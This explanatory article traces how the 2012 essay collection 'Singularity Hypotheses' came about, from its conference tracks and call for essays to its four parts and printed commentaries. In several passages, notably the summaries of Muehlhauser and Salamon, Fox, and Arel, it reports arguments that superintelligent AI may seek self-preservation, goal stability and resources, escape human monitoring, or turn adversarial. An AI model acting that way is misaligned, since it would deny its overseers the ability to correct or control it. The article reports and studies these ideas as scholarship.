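# Singularity Hypotheses (2012): How the Book Came About and How It Was Designed

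## The book, its editors and the conference sessions behind it

*Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment* is a collection of essays on the conjecture that accelerating technology will, within decades, change human civilization beyond recognition. Amnon H. Eden, James H. Moor, Johnny H. Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited it for Springer, which released it in April 2013 with a 2012 copyright, so citations differ on the year. The book has 441 pages and twenty chapters, made up of an overview and nineteen essays. Most of the essays are followed by a short critical commentary by someone else. Both believers and sceptics contributed. The book grew out of two conference sessions that Eden chaired, in Barcelona in 2009 and in Munich in 2010.

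### The basic concepts

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had spoken of ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in the overview that opens *Singularity Hypotheses*, define a technological singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the twenty-first century. This definition does not include a cause, and for that they turn to two scenarios, which they regard as very different.

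In one scenario, an intelligence explosion, a term from the statistician I. J. Good, would lead to artificial superintelligence. Intelligent software would improve itself or design a better successor, with each generation arriving sooner than the last. Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of any human, and the term covers enhanced people as well as machines. The other scenario comes from transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. They expect enhancement to produce posthumans, descendants who have overcome ageing, disease and death and are so altered that they no longer count as human.

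Whole brain emulation fits neither scenario neatly. An emulation, or "upload", is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does, so it is software, but copied from a person. Eden and colleagues discuss it alongside posthumans, but in chapter 2 of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon count it as a kind of artificial intelligence. They care that the copy should work as human cognition does, and they note that engineers could build one without first understanding how general intelligence arises, because evolution has already produced the program.

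Because accounts of the singularity disagree about its causes and about whether it would take hours or years, Eden and colleagues concede that the notion may not be coherent. They instead use a working test, under which a manuscript is about a singularity hypothesis if it deals with both acceleration and discontinuity. Acceleration means growth in the rate of some quantity, such as computing power per dollar, and discontinuity means a turning point in human history. Eden later added a third condition. The test concerns only a manuscript's subject, so an essay against the singularity can pass as easily as one in favour.

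The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known champion of acceleration. In a 1999 book he developed what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds, roughly, that technological progress speeds up in a regular way that forecasters can project forward. Eden and colleagues set out the argument that advocates base on such trends. Advocates argue that progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to think it will go on accelerating for several more decades, and that if it does, the results will transform bodies, minds, societies and economies. They conclude that this transformation is likely. Kurzweil expects it in about 2045. Critics of the premises mostly dispute that the acceleration will continue. Theodore Modis, for example, a forecaster who contributed an essay to the volume, holds that technologies that seem to be taking off always level out.

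### The editors and the series

Eden was a computer scientist at the University of Essex with a master's degree in machine learning and a doctorate in software engineering. He also wrote on the philosophy of computer science. In his calls for papers he gave a second affiliation, the Center for Inquiry in Amherst, New York, which promotes scientific scepticism. The other three editors worked in philosophy: Moor at Dartmouth College, Søraker at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, and Steinhart at William Paterson University in New Jersey.

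Moor had been writing about the ethics of new technology for years. *References* (2010), a reading list that the four editors put on the book's website, includes his article on why emerging technologies need better ethics, a chapter on whether people should let computers "get under our skins", and a 2009 set of questions and answers on human enhancement that he wrote with three others.

Moor and Eden had by then also written a paper together. *Two Paradoxes of Transhumanism*, which they gave at the Barcelona conference, argued that some human enhancements, including the amplification of intelligence, can be neither understood nor cogently evaluated (Eden and Moor 2009). They called the two difficulties the intelligence horizon paradox and the value paradox. Judging by these names, the argument is that people cannot know what an intelligence much greater than their own would be like, and that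 they have only their present values with which to judge a being whose values may differ. Eden and Moor concluded that it is unclear in what sense "strong transhumanism" could be a well-defined goal, or should be one. This objection is more interesting than the usual one, that the technology will not work, because it applies even if the technology does work. Two of the future editors were therefore already treating the clarity of the idea as the problem a year before they asked anyone for an essay.

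Steinhart brought historical expertise to the book. In 2008 he published a study of transhumanism and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit who wrote about evolution converging on a final "omega point", and in 2012 he published a chapter on digital versions of the resurrection. Critics often say that belief in a singularity is religion in technical language, and an editor who knew the theology could take that charge seriously without endorsing it. Steinhart was probably responsible for the historical part of the overview, which traces the idea through Hegel, Samuel Butler, Charles Sanders Peirce and Henry Adams. There, Eden and colleagues trace much of Kurzweil's religious language to Teilhard. Søraker is the only editor who did not sign the overview. David Pearce, who contributed an essay on the biological route to superintelligence, signed it in his place.

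Springer published the volume in its Frontiers Collection, a series covering subjects from quantum physics and relativity to consciousness and complex systems. Four of the seven series editors worked in physics departments. According to the statement of aims at the front of *Singularity Hypotheses*, books in the series take up "challenging and open problems at the forefront of modern science" and the related philosophical debates. Unlike ordinary research monographs, they are meant to be accessible to scientifically literate non-specialists and to encourage working scientists to think about controversial questions outside their own field.

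Of those aims, accessibility was the easy one for this book to meet. In *About the Volume*, on their website, the editors describe the essays as "jargon-free" and peer-reviewed. But a series on open problems in science assumes that each book's subject is one, and the critics denied this of the singularity. Eden and colleagues asked in their overview whether the technological singularity is "an open problem in science", and they made the answer depend on whether the hypothesis could be restated so that evidence might refute it.

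### Barcelona and Munich

The European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP) brought together philosophers and computer scientists. Eden ran a track, a themed series of talks, at two successive meetings, held at the Autonomous University of Barcelona on 2–4 July 2009 and the Technical University of Munich on 4–6 October 2010. Both tracks were titled "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies", but the topics in his two calls for papers differed.

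| Barcelona, 2009 | Munich, 2010 |
|---|---|
| Empirical assessments of the law of accelerating returns; historical analysis of the law | Claims and evidence about acceleration |
| Reliability of technological forecasts | Critical analysis of past and future predictions; forecasts of computing phenomena and their impact |
| Impact of acceleration on science and society by 2050 | No counterpart |
| Hazards of technological acceleration, and preventative measures | Safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence, and preventative measures |
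| Nature of the technological singularity | Its nature and its outcome |
| Nature of an intelligence explosion | Its nature and possible outcomes |
| Beyond the "event horizon" of the singularity | The same |
| No counterpart | Prospects and timeframes of transhuman breakthroughs |

Eden's 2009 *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies* starts from Kurzweil's law. Its opening paragraph moves from paradigm shifts in biology, history and technology to an accelerating rate of progress, and then to the law, which others had used to try to unify biological, cultural and technological evolution. Eden then presents von Neumann's remark as a consequence of the law, although von Neumann died in 1957, before Kurzweil formulated it. Half of the eight topics concern acceleration. The publishing plan also reflected this focus, as Eden offered to consider papers for a special issue of *Technological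 Forecasting and Social Change*, which had published a critique of Kurzweil by Modis in 2006.

A year later Eden no longer named the law. He wrote instead of an accelerating rate of evolution "however measured", and invited "claims and evidence" rather than assessments of that law. He also added ethics to the list of standpoints. The largest change is in the row on hazards. Eden kept the phrase about preventative measures, but the danger changed from technological acceleration in general to artificial general intelligence, meaning machine intelligence that is not confined to a narrow task. The track now covered AI safety as well as forecasting. Eden also gave more room to the human route. In 2009 he had described the explosive progress that transhumanists expect as running parallel to that of machines. In 2010 he called it "parallel or alternative", which is close to the overview's later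 division into two scenarios.

Some readers welcomed the track for its respectability. Chris Peterson of the Foresight Institute, best known for promoting nanotechnology, shared the 2010 call and remarked that the chair was "a real computer scientist", so the track should be more substantial than popular discussions of the subject. Carl Shulman, who had spoken in Barcelona, recommended it on the discussion site LessWrong. He added that he had heard the Singularity Institute might pay travel costs for selected papers, and told anyone interested to write to Anna Salamon. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Though tentative and second-hand, the offer shows that an organisation with a firm position on the subject wanted its side represented at the conference. Salamon later co-wrote the first essay in the volume.

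Under Shulman's post, a reader complained that the topics left out economics and politics. Someone evidently speaking for the organisers replied that they would personally like to see both, but that a track at a conference on computing and philosophy had to stay within those themes. A book had no such limit, and the editors invited economists, among others. James Miller's essay on the incentives of a firm that might bring about a singularity would have been hard to place in either track.

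Eden later remembered researchers from the Singularity Institute, Dartmouth (Moor's college) and elsewhere presenting work in Barcelona. The discussions Eden recalled included methods of probabilistic risk assessment and a comparison between a possible AI arms race and the Cold War. That comparison sounds very like the one in Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). Several writers had called for regulation to slow research down until it was safe, and others had replied that rival jurisdictions would undercut any such rule, as they had with nuclear weapons. Shulman asked how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons, and therefore how far the analogy could be relied on.

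At least one paper in Munich directly addressed the new topic of safe and unsafe AI. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman 2010), published in the conference proceedings, replies to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become kind of its own accord. Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, summarised a talk by Joshua Fox on the same thesis at the end of that month. According to Cannon (2010), Fox distinguished benevolence that is advantageous from benevolence that is a goal in itself. Benevolence is advantageous only where others can monitor, reward and punish, he argued, and humans may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence. He also argued that intelligence does not imply benevolence as a goal, whether the machine's goals are simple or complex. Fox and Roman Yampolskiy later wrote for the volume about how little machine minds need to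 resemble human ones.

Eden also spoke in Munich. According to his summary (Eden 2010), the talk consisted of five questions. What exactly is the singularity hypothesis? Can evidence refute it? Is a singularity a sudden break or a long wave, and is "singularity" even the right word? What evidence suggests that one will occur by 2050? What, if anything, is accelerating, and by which measure? The editors later put all five, almost word for word, at the top of the list they gave to contributors.

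### From the tracks to a book

Six years later, in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for a London think tank on whose board he sat, Eden explained why the tracks led to a book. He wrote that critics had offered many valid arguments against the singularity, but that by 2009 his enquiry had reached no satisfactory result because it was unclear which arguments they were attacking. Accounts disagreed about the singularity's causes, consequences and timescale, and even about whether the superintelligence would be machine or human. He says he organised the tracks to clarify this, and that their main conclusion was that the issues needed more clarification and no proper debate on the merits had yet taken place. By his account, the editors therefore asked experts with opposing views to address each other in print.

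Eden recalled this in a report he wrote to defend the legitimacy of worrying about AI, and his account probably makes the beginning tidier than it was. Little in the 2009 call suggests that he was unsure what the singularity hypothesis was. The call starts from the law of accelerating returns and invites tests of it. His paper with Moor is better evidence that he already had doubts about clarity, though they were about transhumanism in particular. His account fits 2010 well, since the Munich talk opens with the question he says was troubling him.

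Eden recalls in the 2016 report that none of the participants argued that the risks of AI should be ignored, which may explain more than the reason he gives. If so, the tracks could not have staged the debate he wanted, however many years he ran them, because one side was absent. A call for papers reaches people who already think the subject is worth a trip to Munich, so anyone who wanted the dismissive critics would have to invite them by name.

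Before the Munich meeting, Shulman told LessWrong's readers that good papers could "help to legitimate and cultivate the field" and so lower the risk of human extinction, though he allowed that poor ones could have the opposite effect. He assumed there was a field, or the start of one, and that it needed better work and more standing. Eden, looking back, thought it lacked an opposition. The two aims are compatible up to a point. The editors ended their overview by hoping that "singularity studies" would become a rigorous scholarly discipline, which is closer to Shulman's wish than to Eden's later account of a debate that had not happened. Eden dates their call for essays to 15 October 2010, nine days after the conference closed, so they had very likely been planning the book before the second track met.

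## The call for essays and the road to publication

The call soon reached people beyond the philosophers who had come to Munich. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, posted it on its blog. The foundation's *Archive for the 'futurism' category* (2010) dates the post 9 November 2010, a little over nine weeks before abstracts were due.

### What the editors asked for

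*The Singularity Hypothesis*, the call for essays signed by Eden, Søraker, Moor and Steinhart, opened with a choice: either an intelligence explosion poses "a genuine existential risk", a threat to humanity's survival, or Alan Turing, Stephen Hawking and the futurist Alvin Toffler had deluded themselves with visions "straight from Cloud Cuckooland". The editors then asked whether superintelligent machines, brain emulations and transhumans deserve ridicule, or whether the sceptics are short-sighted and guilty of "carbon chauvinism", the prejudice that only biological creatures can think. They thought these questions were still open because so much of what people hear about the singularity comes from fiction, artists' impressions and "apocalyptic propaganda".

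On LessWrong, one reader objected that the opening was leading because it assumed an intelligence explosion would happen and set anyone who doubted the danger against Turing and Hawking. Another reader thought the first complaint was not quite right but the second obviously was. The objector also doubted that Turing had ever discussed such a danger, but Eden and colleagues quote a 1951 broadcast in which he said that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". The editors had grounds for naming him, but this was still an odd way to address sceptics, whom the book needed, because they had to begin by explaining that they meant no disrespect to Turing.

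The rest of the call is more sober. The editors wanted essays that analysed the hypothesis, assessed its empirical content, examined the evidence or explored the implications, in language "divorced from speculative and irrational line of argumentation". Presumably they meant that authors should give reasons for their forecasts, since nobody had observed a superintelligence and a literal ban on speculation would rule out most of the subject.

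Authors had to submit an extended abstract of 500 to 1,000 words by 15 January 2011, explaining which of the editors' central questions they would address and how. They then had until 30 September to submit a full essay of about 7,000 words. The editors tentatively planned to notify them on "30 February 2012", a date that does not exist. Proofs were planned for the end of April, and publication by the end of that year.

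The editors set the length of an essay at fifteen pages and warned that anything three times as long was unlikely to fit, but they did not hold everyone to the limit. In the printed book, Pearce's essay takes up nearly forty pages and Modis's about thirty, while Dennis Bray's, on the biochemistry of the brain, takes up only ten. Printed and manuscript pages differ, but fifteen manuscript pages, or roughly 7,000 words, would not fill forty printed ones. One LessWrong reader considered submitting a general introduction to the Singularity Institute's views but worried that it would not fit in fifteen pages. Muehlhauser and Salamon eventually wrote something close to that introduction, and it takes up twenty-six pages.

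### The fifteen central questions

The editors put the central questions on a separate web page and later printed them in the overview as a plain numbered list. Here they are shortened and grouped by subject, with their original numbers.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| What is claimed | **1.** What exactly is the singularity hypothesis? **3.** Is a singularity a sudden break, like a phase transition, or a long process, like Toffler's "waves" of social change? **15.** Can there be several singularities, including past ones, or narrow ones in a field such as chess or face recognition? |
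| How to test it | **2.** What is its empirical content, and could evidence refute or corroborate it? **4.** What evidence points to a singularity by 2050? |
| What is accelerating | **5.** What, if anything, is accelerating, and by which metrics? **6.** Which milestones would come first? **7.** Do Moore's law, on the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, and the law of accelerating returns have the standing of the laws of thermodynamics? |
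| Machine intelligence | **8.** Under what conditions would an intelligence explosion occur, and how likely is it? **9.** What evidence shows that machine intelligence has been rising, and can anyone reliably extrapolate it? **10.** When would a machine's intelligence count as equal to a human's? |
| Enhancement and emulation | **11.** What would it mean for technological evolution to replace biological evolution, and how different would posthumans be? **12.** What does the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores, say about the future? **13.** How detailed must a working brain emulation be, what would it experience, and how far would it be human? |
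| Consequences | **14.** How would a singularity affect society, for example in ethics, politics, economics, warfare, medicine and religion? |

The first five questions are the ones Eden had asked in Munich, in the same order, and all five concern the hypothesis in general. Only the ten questions the editors added deal with machines, brains and posthumans, and these gave neuroscientists and economists questions they could answer.

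None of the call's fifteen questions is about how to make a superintelligent machine safe. Question 14, on consequences, comes closest. This is surprising, because Eden had invited papers on safe and unsafe machine intelligence for Munich, and the call opens with existential risk. The subject came into the book more through the contributors than through the list of questions. The second of the book's four parts is about the values and behaviour of superintelligent machines, and several of its essays propose ways to make them friendly to humans.

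### A coherent and falsifiable conjecture

Eden and colleagues hoped these questions would turn the singularity into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture". A conjecture is coherent if its parts do not contradict one another, and falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "A singularity will come eventually" is not falsifiable, because one could always come later.

A testable answer to Question 5 would take a lot of work. Suppose an author replies that economic output is accelerating. The overview gives an example from Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who wrote in 1970 that the output of advanced societies doubled every fifteen years and that the doubling times were shrinking. A constant doubling time means ordinary exponential growth, in which output rises by the same percentage each year and never becomes infinite. Shrinking doubling times are a much stronger claim. If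 each doubling took two-thirds as long as the one before, the doublings would take 15 years, then 10, then 6.7 and so on. The endless series would add up to 15 / (1 − 2/3) = 45 years, at which point the curve on a graph would go vertical. No real economy could follow that curve all the way, but this version of the claim could be tested well before then, because it would be false if the second doubling took twelve years instead of ten.

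The author would also have to rule out the obvious alternative, the levelling-off that Modis predicts. His model is the S-curve (a logistic function), which looks exponential at first. Its growth rate is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *r* is the initial growth rate, *x* the present level and *K* the ceiling. When the technology has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which ordinary noise in the data could easily hide. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved. Anyone who projects an exponential trend forward therefore has to say when the S-curve would visibly diverge from it and how precise the measurements must be by then.

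Even a confirmed acceleration would not be a singularity. Eric Chaisson, the astrophysicist who wrote the volume's last essay, accepts acceleration but denies that the next step will matter more than earlier ones did. A testable answer must therefore include some measure of the break itself, which is probably the hardest thing to supply. The overview's definition has a mid-century deadline but no threshold for how radical the change must be.

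Some of the abstracts the editors accepted could not have met this standard. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden argued that descendants of humanity might split off from it in ways that nobody could anticipate without simulations powerful enough to bring on a singularity themselves. He thought people could know how the split might occur, or judge it ethically, only by becoming posthuman or being there to see it. This is a serious philosophical answer to question 11, but the decisive evidence would come only after the event. The editors state in *About the Volume* that each essay examines answers that restate the hypothesis in falsifiable form, which is a fair account of what they asked for but overstates what they received.

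Other abstracts kept closer to the editors' list of questions. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) promised to set out which assumptions would make such an explosion plausible, what evidence supports them and why it matters. These topics are close to questions 8, 9 and 14. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) discussed whole brain emulation, the subject of question 13. He called it the most conservative route to a mind that can run on something other than a brain, because engineers need only identify the brain's operations at the right "scope and resolution" and reproduce them. The editors had asked which resolution is right, but he left that open in the abstract.

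### Finding the contributors

The editors advertised for essays and also invited some. Their call ended by asking readers to forward it to anyone who might contribute, and at least one pair of authors joined this way. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, Muehlhauser thanked a reader for suggesting "in February" that he submit an abstract. The year must be 2011, since the editors posted the abstract that November. He therefore first thought of applying at least two weeks after the January deadline, but the editors still accepted the essay.

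The editors mention only invitations in their later descriptions. In the publisher's blurb, Eden and colleagues write that they "invited prominent computer scientists, physicists, philosophers, biologists, economists and other thinkers". In 2016 Eden went further, recalling that they had invited "virtually all" the scientists and philosophers who had studied the subject. He lists no names, so it is impossible to check how broad the invitations were or who declined. Editors of collections often use both a call for essays and invitations, but apart from Muehlhauser and his co-author Louie Helm, it is hard to tell which contributors answered the call and which were invited.

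Two of the texts existed before the call. *References* includes the interim report of a panel on long-term AI futures, dated August 2009, which became chapter 15. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on friendly AI is a shortened version of a paper he published in 2008, according to *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013), the announcement by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. The overview's statement that the volume contains "the contributions received in response to this challenge" is therefore slightly imprecise.

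A LessWrong reader had predicted that places in the book would go to people already known for their views, "probably with a heavy bias toward academics". The first part of the prediction was about right, but the editors did not confine the book to universities. MIRI counted four chapters by its own researchers and associates, and Koene gave his affiliation as a company, Halcyon Molecular.

### Peer review and commentary

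The editors called the volume peer-reviewed from the start, and there is some outside support for this. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Muehlhauser described the essay as "under peer review" for the book, and by 31 March 2012 he had replaced the draft with a preprint. In *About the Volume*, the editors describe both the essays and the commentaries as peer-reviewed. The publisher's blurb shares much of that page's wording and includes "jargon-free" but not "peer-reviewed".

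None of these statements gives the number of reviewers, whether they knew the authors' names, or how many essays the editors rejected. It is reasonable to believe that the essays were reviewed, but the label doesn't show how strict the review was. Muehlhauser also asked LessWrong for comments. Readers of the machine ethics draft praised it warmly, complained about the fonts, and said he had spent a long time on the problem and very little on what a solution would look like.

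The commentaries were optional at first. In the call, Eden and colleagues wrote that commentary on "selected essays" "may also be solicited", and warned that they might ask some authors to make their submissions available for it. Eden later remembered that the editors invited known critics to write a short rebuttal to each essay. At some point after the call, then, the editors made commentaries the general rule, although not every essay in the printed book has one. Eden came to regard the rebuttals as a crucial contribution to the debate, and he did not mention in his 2016 account that they had once been optional.

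### From abstracts to a printed book

The editors posted abstracts on the project's blog to show the book taking shape. The abstract by Salamon and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, appeared in January 2011, Koene's in April and Roden's in July. Muehlhauser and Helm's followed on 18 November, seven weeks after full essays were due. The printed version of the essay Salamon and Bostrom had proposed names Muehlhauser instead of Bostrom, and Koene's "competitive developments" became "competitive balance".

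The largest change was that David Chalmers's essay "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" was not in the printed book. Chalmers is a philosopher of mind, and the essay did much to bring the subject to the attention of other philosophers. In *Motivation (David Chalmers)* (2010), a blog post of 25 November, the editors wrote that his essay "clearly sets out the motivation for this volume". They quoted his regret that academics had mostly ignored the singularity, gave the source as "this volume/forthcoming", and hoped that work on the book would help change this. *References* also lists the essay as due to appear in both the volume and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The blog's final *Table of contents* does not include it, and in the overview the editors cite it from the journal without mentioning the earlier plan.

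The book's title changed from singular to plural. The call for essays used *The Singularity Hypothesis*, and Muehlhauser was still using that name when he shared his drafts. By 18 July 2012, when Eden and colleagues posted the opening of the overview, the title was *Singularity Hypotheses*. The book's page on Steinhart's website, by Eden, Moor and colleagues, is still titled *The Singularity Hypothesis*, though its description uses the plural, and the first central question is still what "the" singularity hypothesis is.

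Eden and colleagues announced a "(hopefully) final" table of contents on 15 June 2012. The chapters and their order stayed the same in the book, but at least one title changed. Steve Omohundro's essay is "Rationally-Shaped Artificial Intelligence" on the blog and "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good" in the book. The heading of the commentary that follows it in the book still has the old title.

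The editors aimed to publish by the end of 2012, the year on the copyright page, but Springer released the electronic edition on 3 April 2013 and the hardcover on 13 April. A paperback followed in May 2015.

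## The four parts and the printed commentaries

Eden and colleagues divided the nineteen essays into four parts. Two parts deal with machine superintelligence, one with posthuman superintelligence, and the last with scepticism about either kind of singularity. In the overview, they explain this arrangement and apply their working test of acceleration and discontinuity to the essays.

### Acceleration and discontinuity as a test

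Eden and colleagues call the two conditions jointly necessary and sufficient, but each condition is broad. Acceleration can be in a measured quantity or in the arrival of milestones such as the first vertebrates and the first mammals, and a discontinuity can last for years. They trace the word "singularity" more to black holes than to mathematics. Quantities such as density become meaningless at the centre of a black hole, and Eden and colleagues suggest that IQ scores might likewise become meaningless for a superintelligence. A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary past which outsiders can observe nothing, and Kurzweil and others think a singularity would hide the future in a similar way.

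The book's first essay passes this test, though Muehlhauser and Salamon refuse to assume that Moore's law will continue, or even that progress in AI will speed up rather than slow down. In their essay, acceleration comes later, when machines begin to design better machines. Kurzweil argues in the opposite direction, from a long accelerating trend to a break. Both arguments pass the test, but refuting the trend would leave Muehlhauser and Salamon's largely intact.

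Critics also pass the test, and Chaisson is the clearest example. He measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that passes through each gram of a system every second. The Sun emits about 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its value is only about 2 ergs per second per gram. A 70-kilogram person who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day has a value of about 20,000, and a modern jet aircraft around 30 million. When Chaisson plots such values against when each kind of system appeared, they rise exponentially over fourteen billion years.

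Chaisson accepts acceleration but, unlike Kurzweil, rejects discontinuity, because he expects the next leap to matter no more than earlier ones. His essay is about a singularity because he takes a position on both conditions. Modis disagrees with Kurzweil about acceleration itself, since he denies that it will last.

Modis also wrote the commentary on Chaisson. He calls energy rate density the best attempt to quantify complexity that he has seen, but says nobody will accept that riding a bicycle is ten times as complex as playing the violin. Chaisson's figures make it only four times as complex (200,000 against 50,000), though that is still hard to accept. Modis then reads Chaisson's curves as S-curves and finds in them the slowdown he predicts in his own essay.

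### The four parts

| Part | Essays | Commentaries | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. A Singularity of Artificial Superintelligence | 4 (chapters 2–5) | 5 | 84 |
| II. Concerns About Artificial Superintelligence | 5 (chapters 6–10) | 4 | 96 |
| III. A Singularity of Posthuman Superintelligence | 4 (chapters 11–14) | 3 | 100 |
| IV. Skepticism | 6 (chapters 15–20) | 9 | 141 |

The papers in Part I present machine superintelligence as probable. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, expects an intelligence explosion within a few decades if present trends continue, and Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answer objections to the idea of such an explosion. Part II is about what such machines would want. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Miller argues that a firm capable of building a superintelligence might have an incentive to make it unfriendly.

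These two parts overlap. Itamar Arel's essay is in Part I, but he argues that machines built on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing rewards, would inevitably become humanity's adversaries. That is as much a concern as anything in Part II. In their summary, Eden and colleagues stress the gentler part of his essay, about how people might make relations with such machines more cooperative.

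In Part III, Pearce expects people to rewrite their genetic code and so reach superintelligence as biological beings, while Koene argues for emulated brains. Bray doubts that modelling neurons and synapses would be enough to reproduce a brain, so at least one sceptic about a route to superintelligence appears outside the part on scepticism. Koene wrote the commentary on Bray's paper, but someone else wrote the one on Koene's.

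Part IV, the longest, takes up about a third of the book. It begins with an existing report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. The panellists, all AI researchers, doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was coming, though some wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion". Modis and the philosophers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti dispute the trends. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that singularity believers have rebuilt religion with software in place of souls. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compare belief in the singularity to a faith that does without evidence.

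Judging by the page numbers in the table of contents, ten essays clearly exceed the fifteen-page limit, two are within about a page of it, and seven fit within it. The shortest is the panel's report, at about five pages.

### Twenty-one commentaries

The printed book has 19 essays and 21 commentaries. Seventeen essays have at least one commentary, and four of these (chapters 4, 15, 16 and 19) have two. Fox and Yampolskiy's essay in chapter 7 and Roden's in chapter 14 have none, so Eden's recollection that each essay had a rebuttal is not quite accurate.

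Roden's essay could have used a printed commentary. Roden argues that because people cannot judge posthumans in advance, those who want to judge them have an interest in helping to create them or in becoming posthuman themselves. He answers the objection that this is reckless by saying that a reasonable rule of caution requires some evidence of danger, and that such evidence would appear only once the technology was close to producing posthumans. A critic might have asked whether it would still be possible to stop at that point.

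Five commentaries are by people who also wrote essays for the book. Koene and Modis wrote one each, Arel commented on the panel's report, Yudkowsky on Plebe and Perconti, and Bringsjord and his co-authors on Schmidhuber. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who had been speaking about the singularity since the 1980s, wrote three commentaries, all in Part IV. The economist Robin Hanson wrote two, and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote one alone and another with Wendell Wallach.

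The sceptics received the most answers. Every essay in Part IV has a commentary, and half have two. Several of these are by the best-known believers. Kurzweil contributed no essay, but his six-page commentary on Modis is the longest in the book. Not all the commentaries are rebuttals. Vinge's response to the panel takes up less than a page and begins with two points he especially agrees with. Arel is harsher, and warns that dismissing human-level machine intelligence could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

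The table of contents lists no replies by the essayists, so each exchange ends after one round. Three of the exchanges show how much the editors could achieve with a single round.

### Hanson on Muehlhauser and Salamon

In chapter 2, Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that vastly superhuman AI could well follow. They add that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, even if the machine is not hostile. Almost any goal, they argue, gives a machine reason to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent and acquire resources. It may incidentally destroy what people value unless its makers have specifically programmed it to protect those things. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore want safety research to outpace capability research.

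Hanson does not dispute the forecasts, but calls such details "mostly irrelevant". He argues that the worry has little to do with AI. Humanity's power has grown at an increasing rate, and values change faster when power does. People who live as long as before, or longer, will therefore spend more of their lives alongside descendants who are more powerful and want different things. He makes the point by quoting Muehlhauser and Salamon with "descendants" in place of "machines". He calls their remedy "value totalitarianism", meaning central control to prevent unwanted changes in values. He thinks it would work only if AI with a transparent design arrived early and performed well, and if either every team agreed on good values or the first to succeed stopped the others.

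Hanson's objection to the remedy is a good one. Muehlhauser and Salamon count it as an advantage that a friendly AI with enough of a lead could "permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs", but they do not discuss who would oversee a system that powerful. His objection to the diagnosis is weaker. Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered his earlier version of it in a footnote, pointing out that this conflict could end the whole human species and not just one group within it. Hanson does not address that answer. His substitution of "descendants" also hides a difference between children and AIs. He says that parents have had "modest success" in passing on their values, but their children at least have human brains and a human upbringing, while an AI would start with whatever goals its makers managed to specify.

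Hanson was probably commenting on a draft. He quotes "social charisma" where the printed essay has "social aptitude", and a remark about people having nothing to offer such machines, which is not in the printed essay. Authors could evidently keep revising after a critic had written, even though they could not publish a reply.

### Kurzweil and Vinge on Modis

Modis expects every exponential trend to turn into an S-curve, so he tries to work out how much growth remains. When a process has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential curve overstates it by *p*/(1 − *p*). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 0.13/0.87, or about 15 per cent, and Modis thinks most readers would no longer confuse the two curves. He places the "knee", Kurzweil's term for the point at which an exponential seems to shoot upwards, at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling for American oil production,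 the number of transistors on Intel's chips and world population. Growth after the knee is therefore at most fourteenfold (1/0.07), which he considers too little for a singularity by the middle of the century.

This calculation assumes that a process cannot have a serious impact on society before it has reached about a tenth of its potential. Modis supports this mainly by analogy, comparing such a process to a tree seedling, which is easily trampled. The curves in his examples had either begun to bend or, in the case of Moore's law, were widely expected to. For a curve that has not bent, the data cannot show where the ceiling is. If computing had reached only a thousandth of its potential, the gap would be 0.1 per cent, too small to detect, and computing could still grow a thousandfold.

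Kurzweil complains that Modis has attacked a thesis that Kurzweil does not hold. He agrees that any one technology follows an S-curve. His law concerns the price-performance of information technology, measured in calculations per second per dollar, and he argues that this keeps rising because a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits. Engineers went from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he expects three-dimensional chips to come next. He also denies equating intelligence with speed. As evidence of progress in software, he cites a planning problem that computers could solve about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

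Much of this is fair, but Kurzweil misreads some of the examples. He treats car accidents and AIDS cases as failed exponentials unrelated to computing, when Modis had used them to argue that society restrains dangerous trends. Kurzweil also dismisses economic output as irrelevant, although Modis was responding to a graph of it in Kurzweil's own book.

Modis and Kurzweil come closest to their real disagreement when they discuss what happens when one S-curve follows another. Modis says that the small curves add up to a larger S-curve, which must itself level off. Kurzweil calls this "not relevant", but it is a direct reply to his argument about successive technologies. His better answer is an estimate, based on the physics of computation, that leaves room for a further improvement of trillions of times. The larger curve would then have a ceiling, but a distant one. He does not show the calculation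 in the commentary, so readers have to check it in his book.

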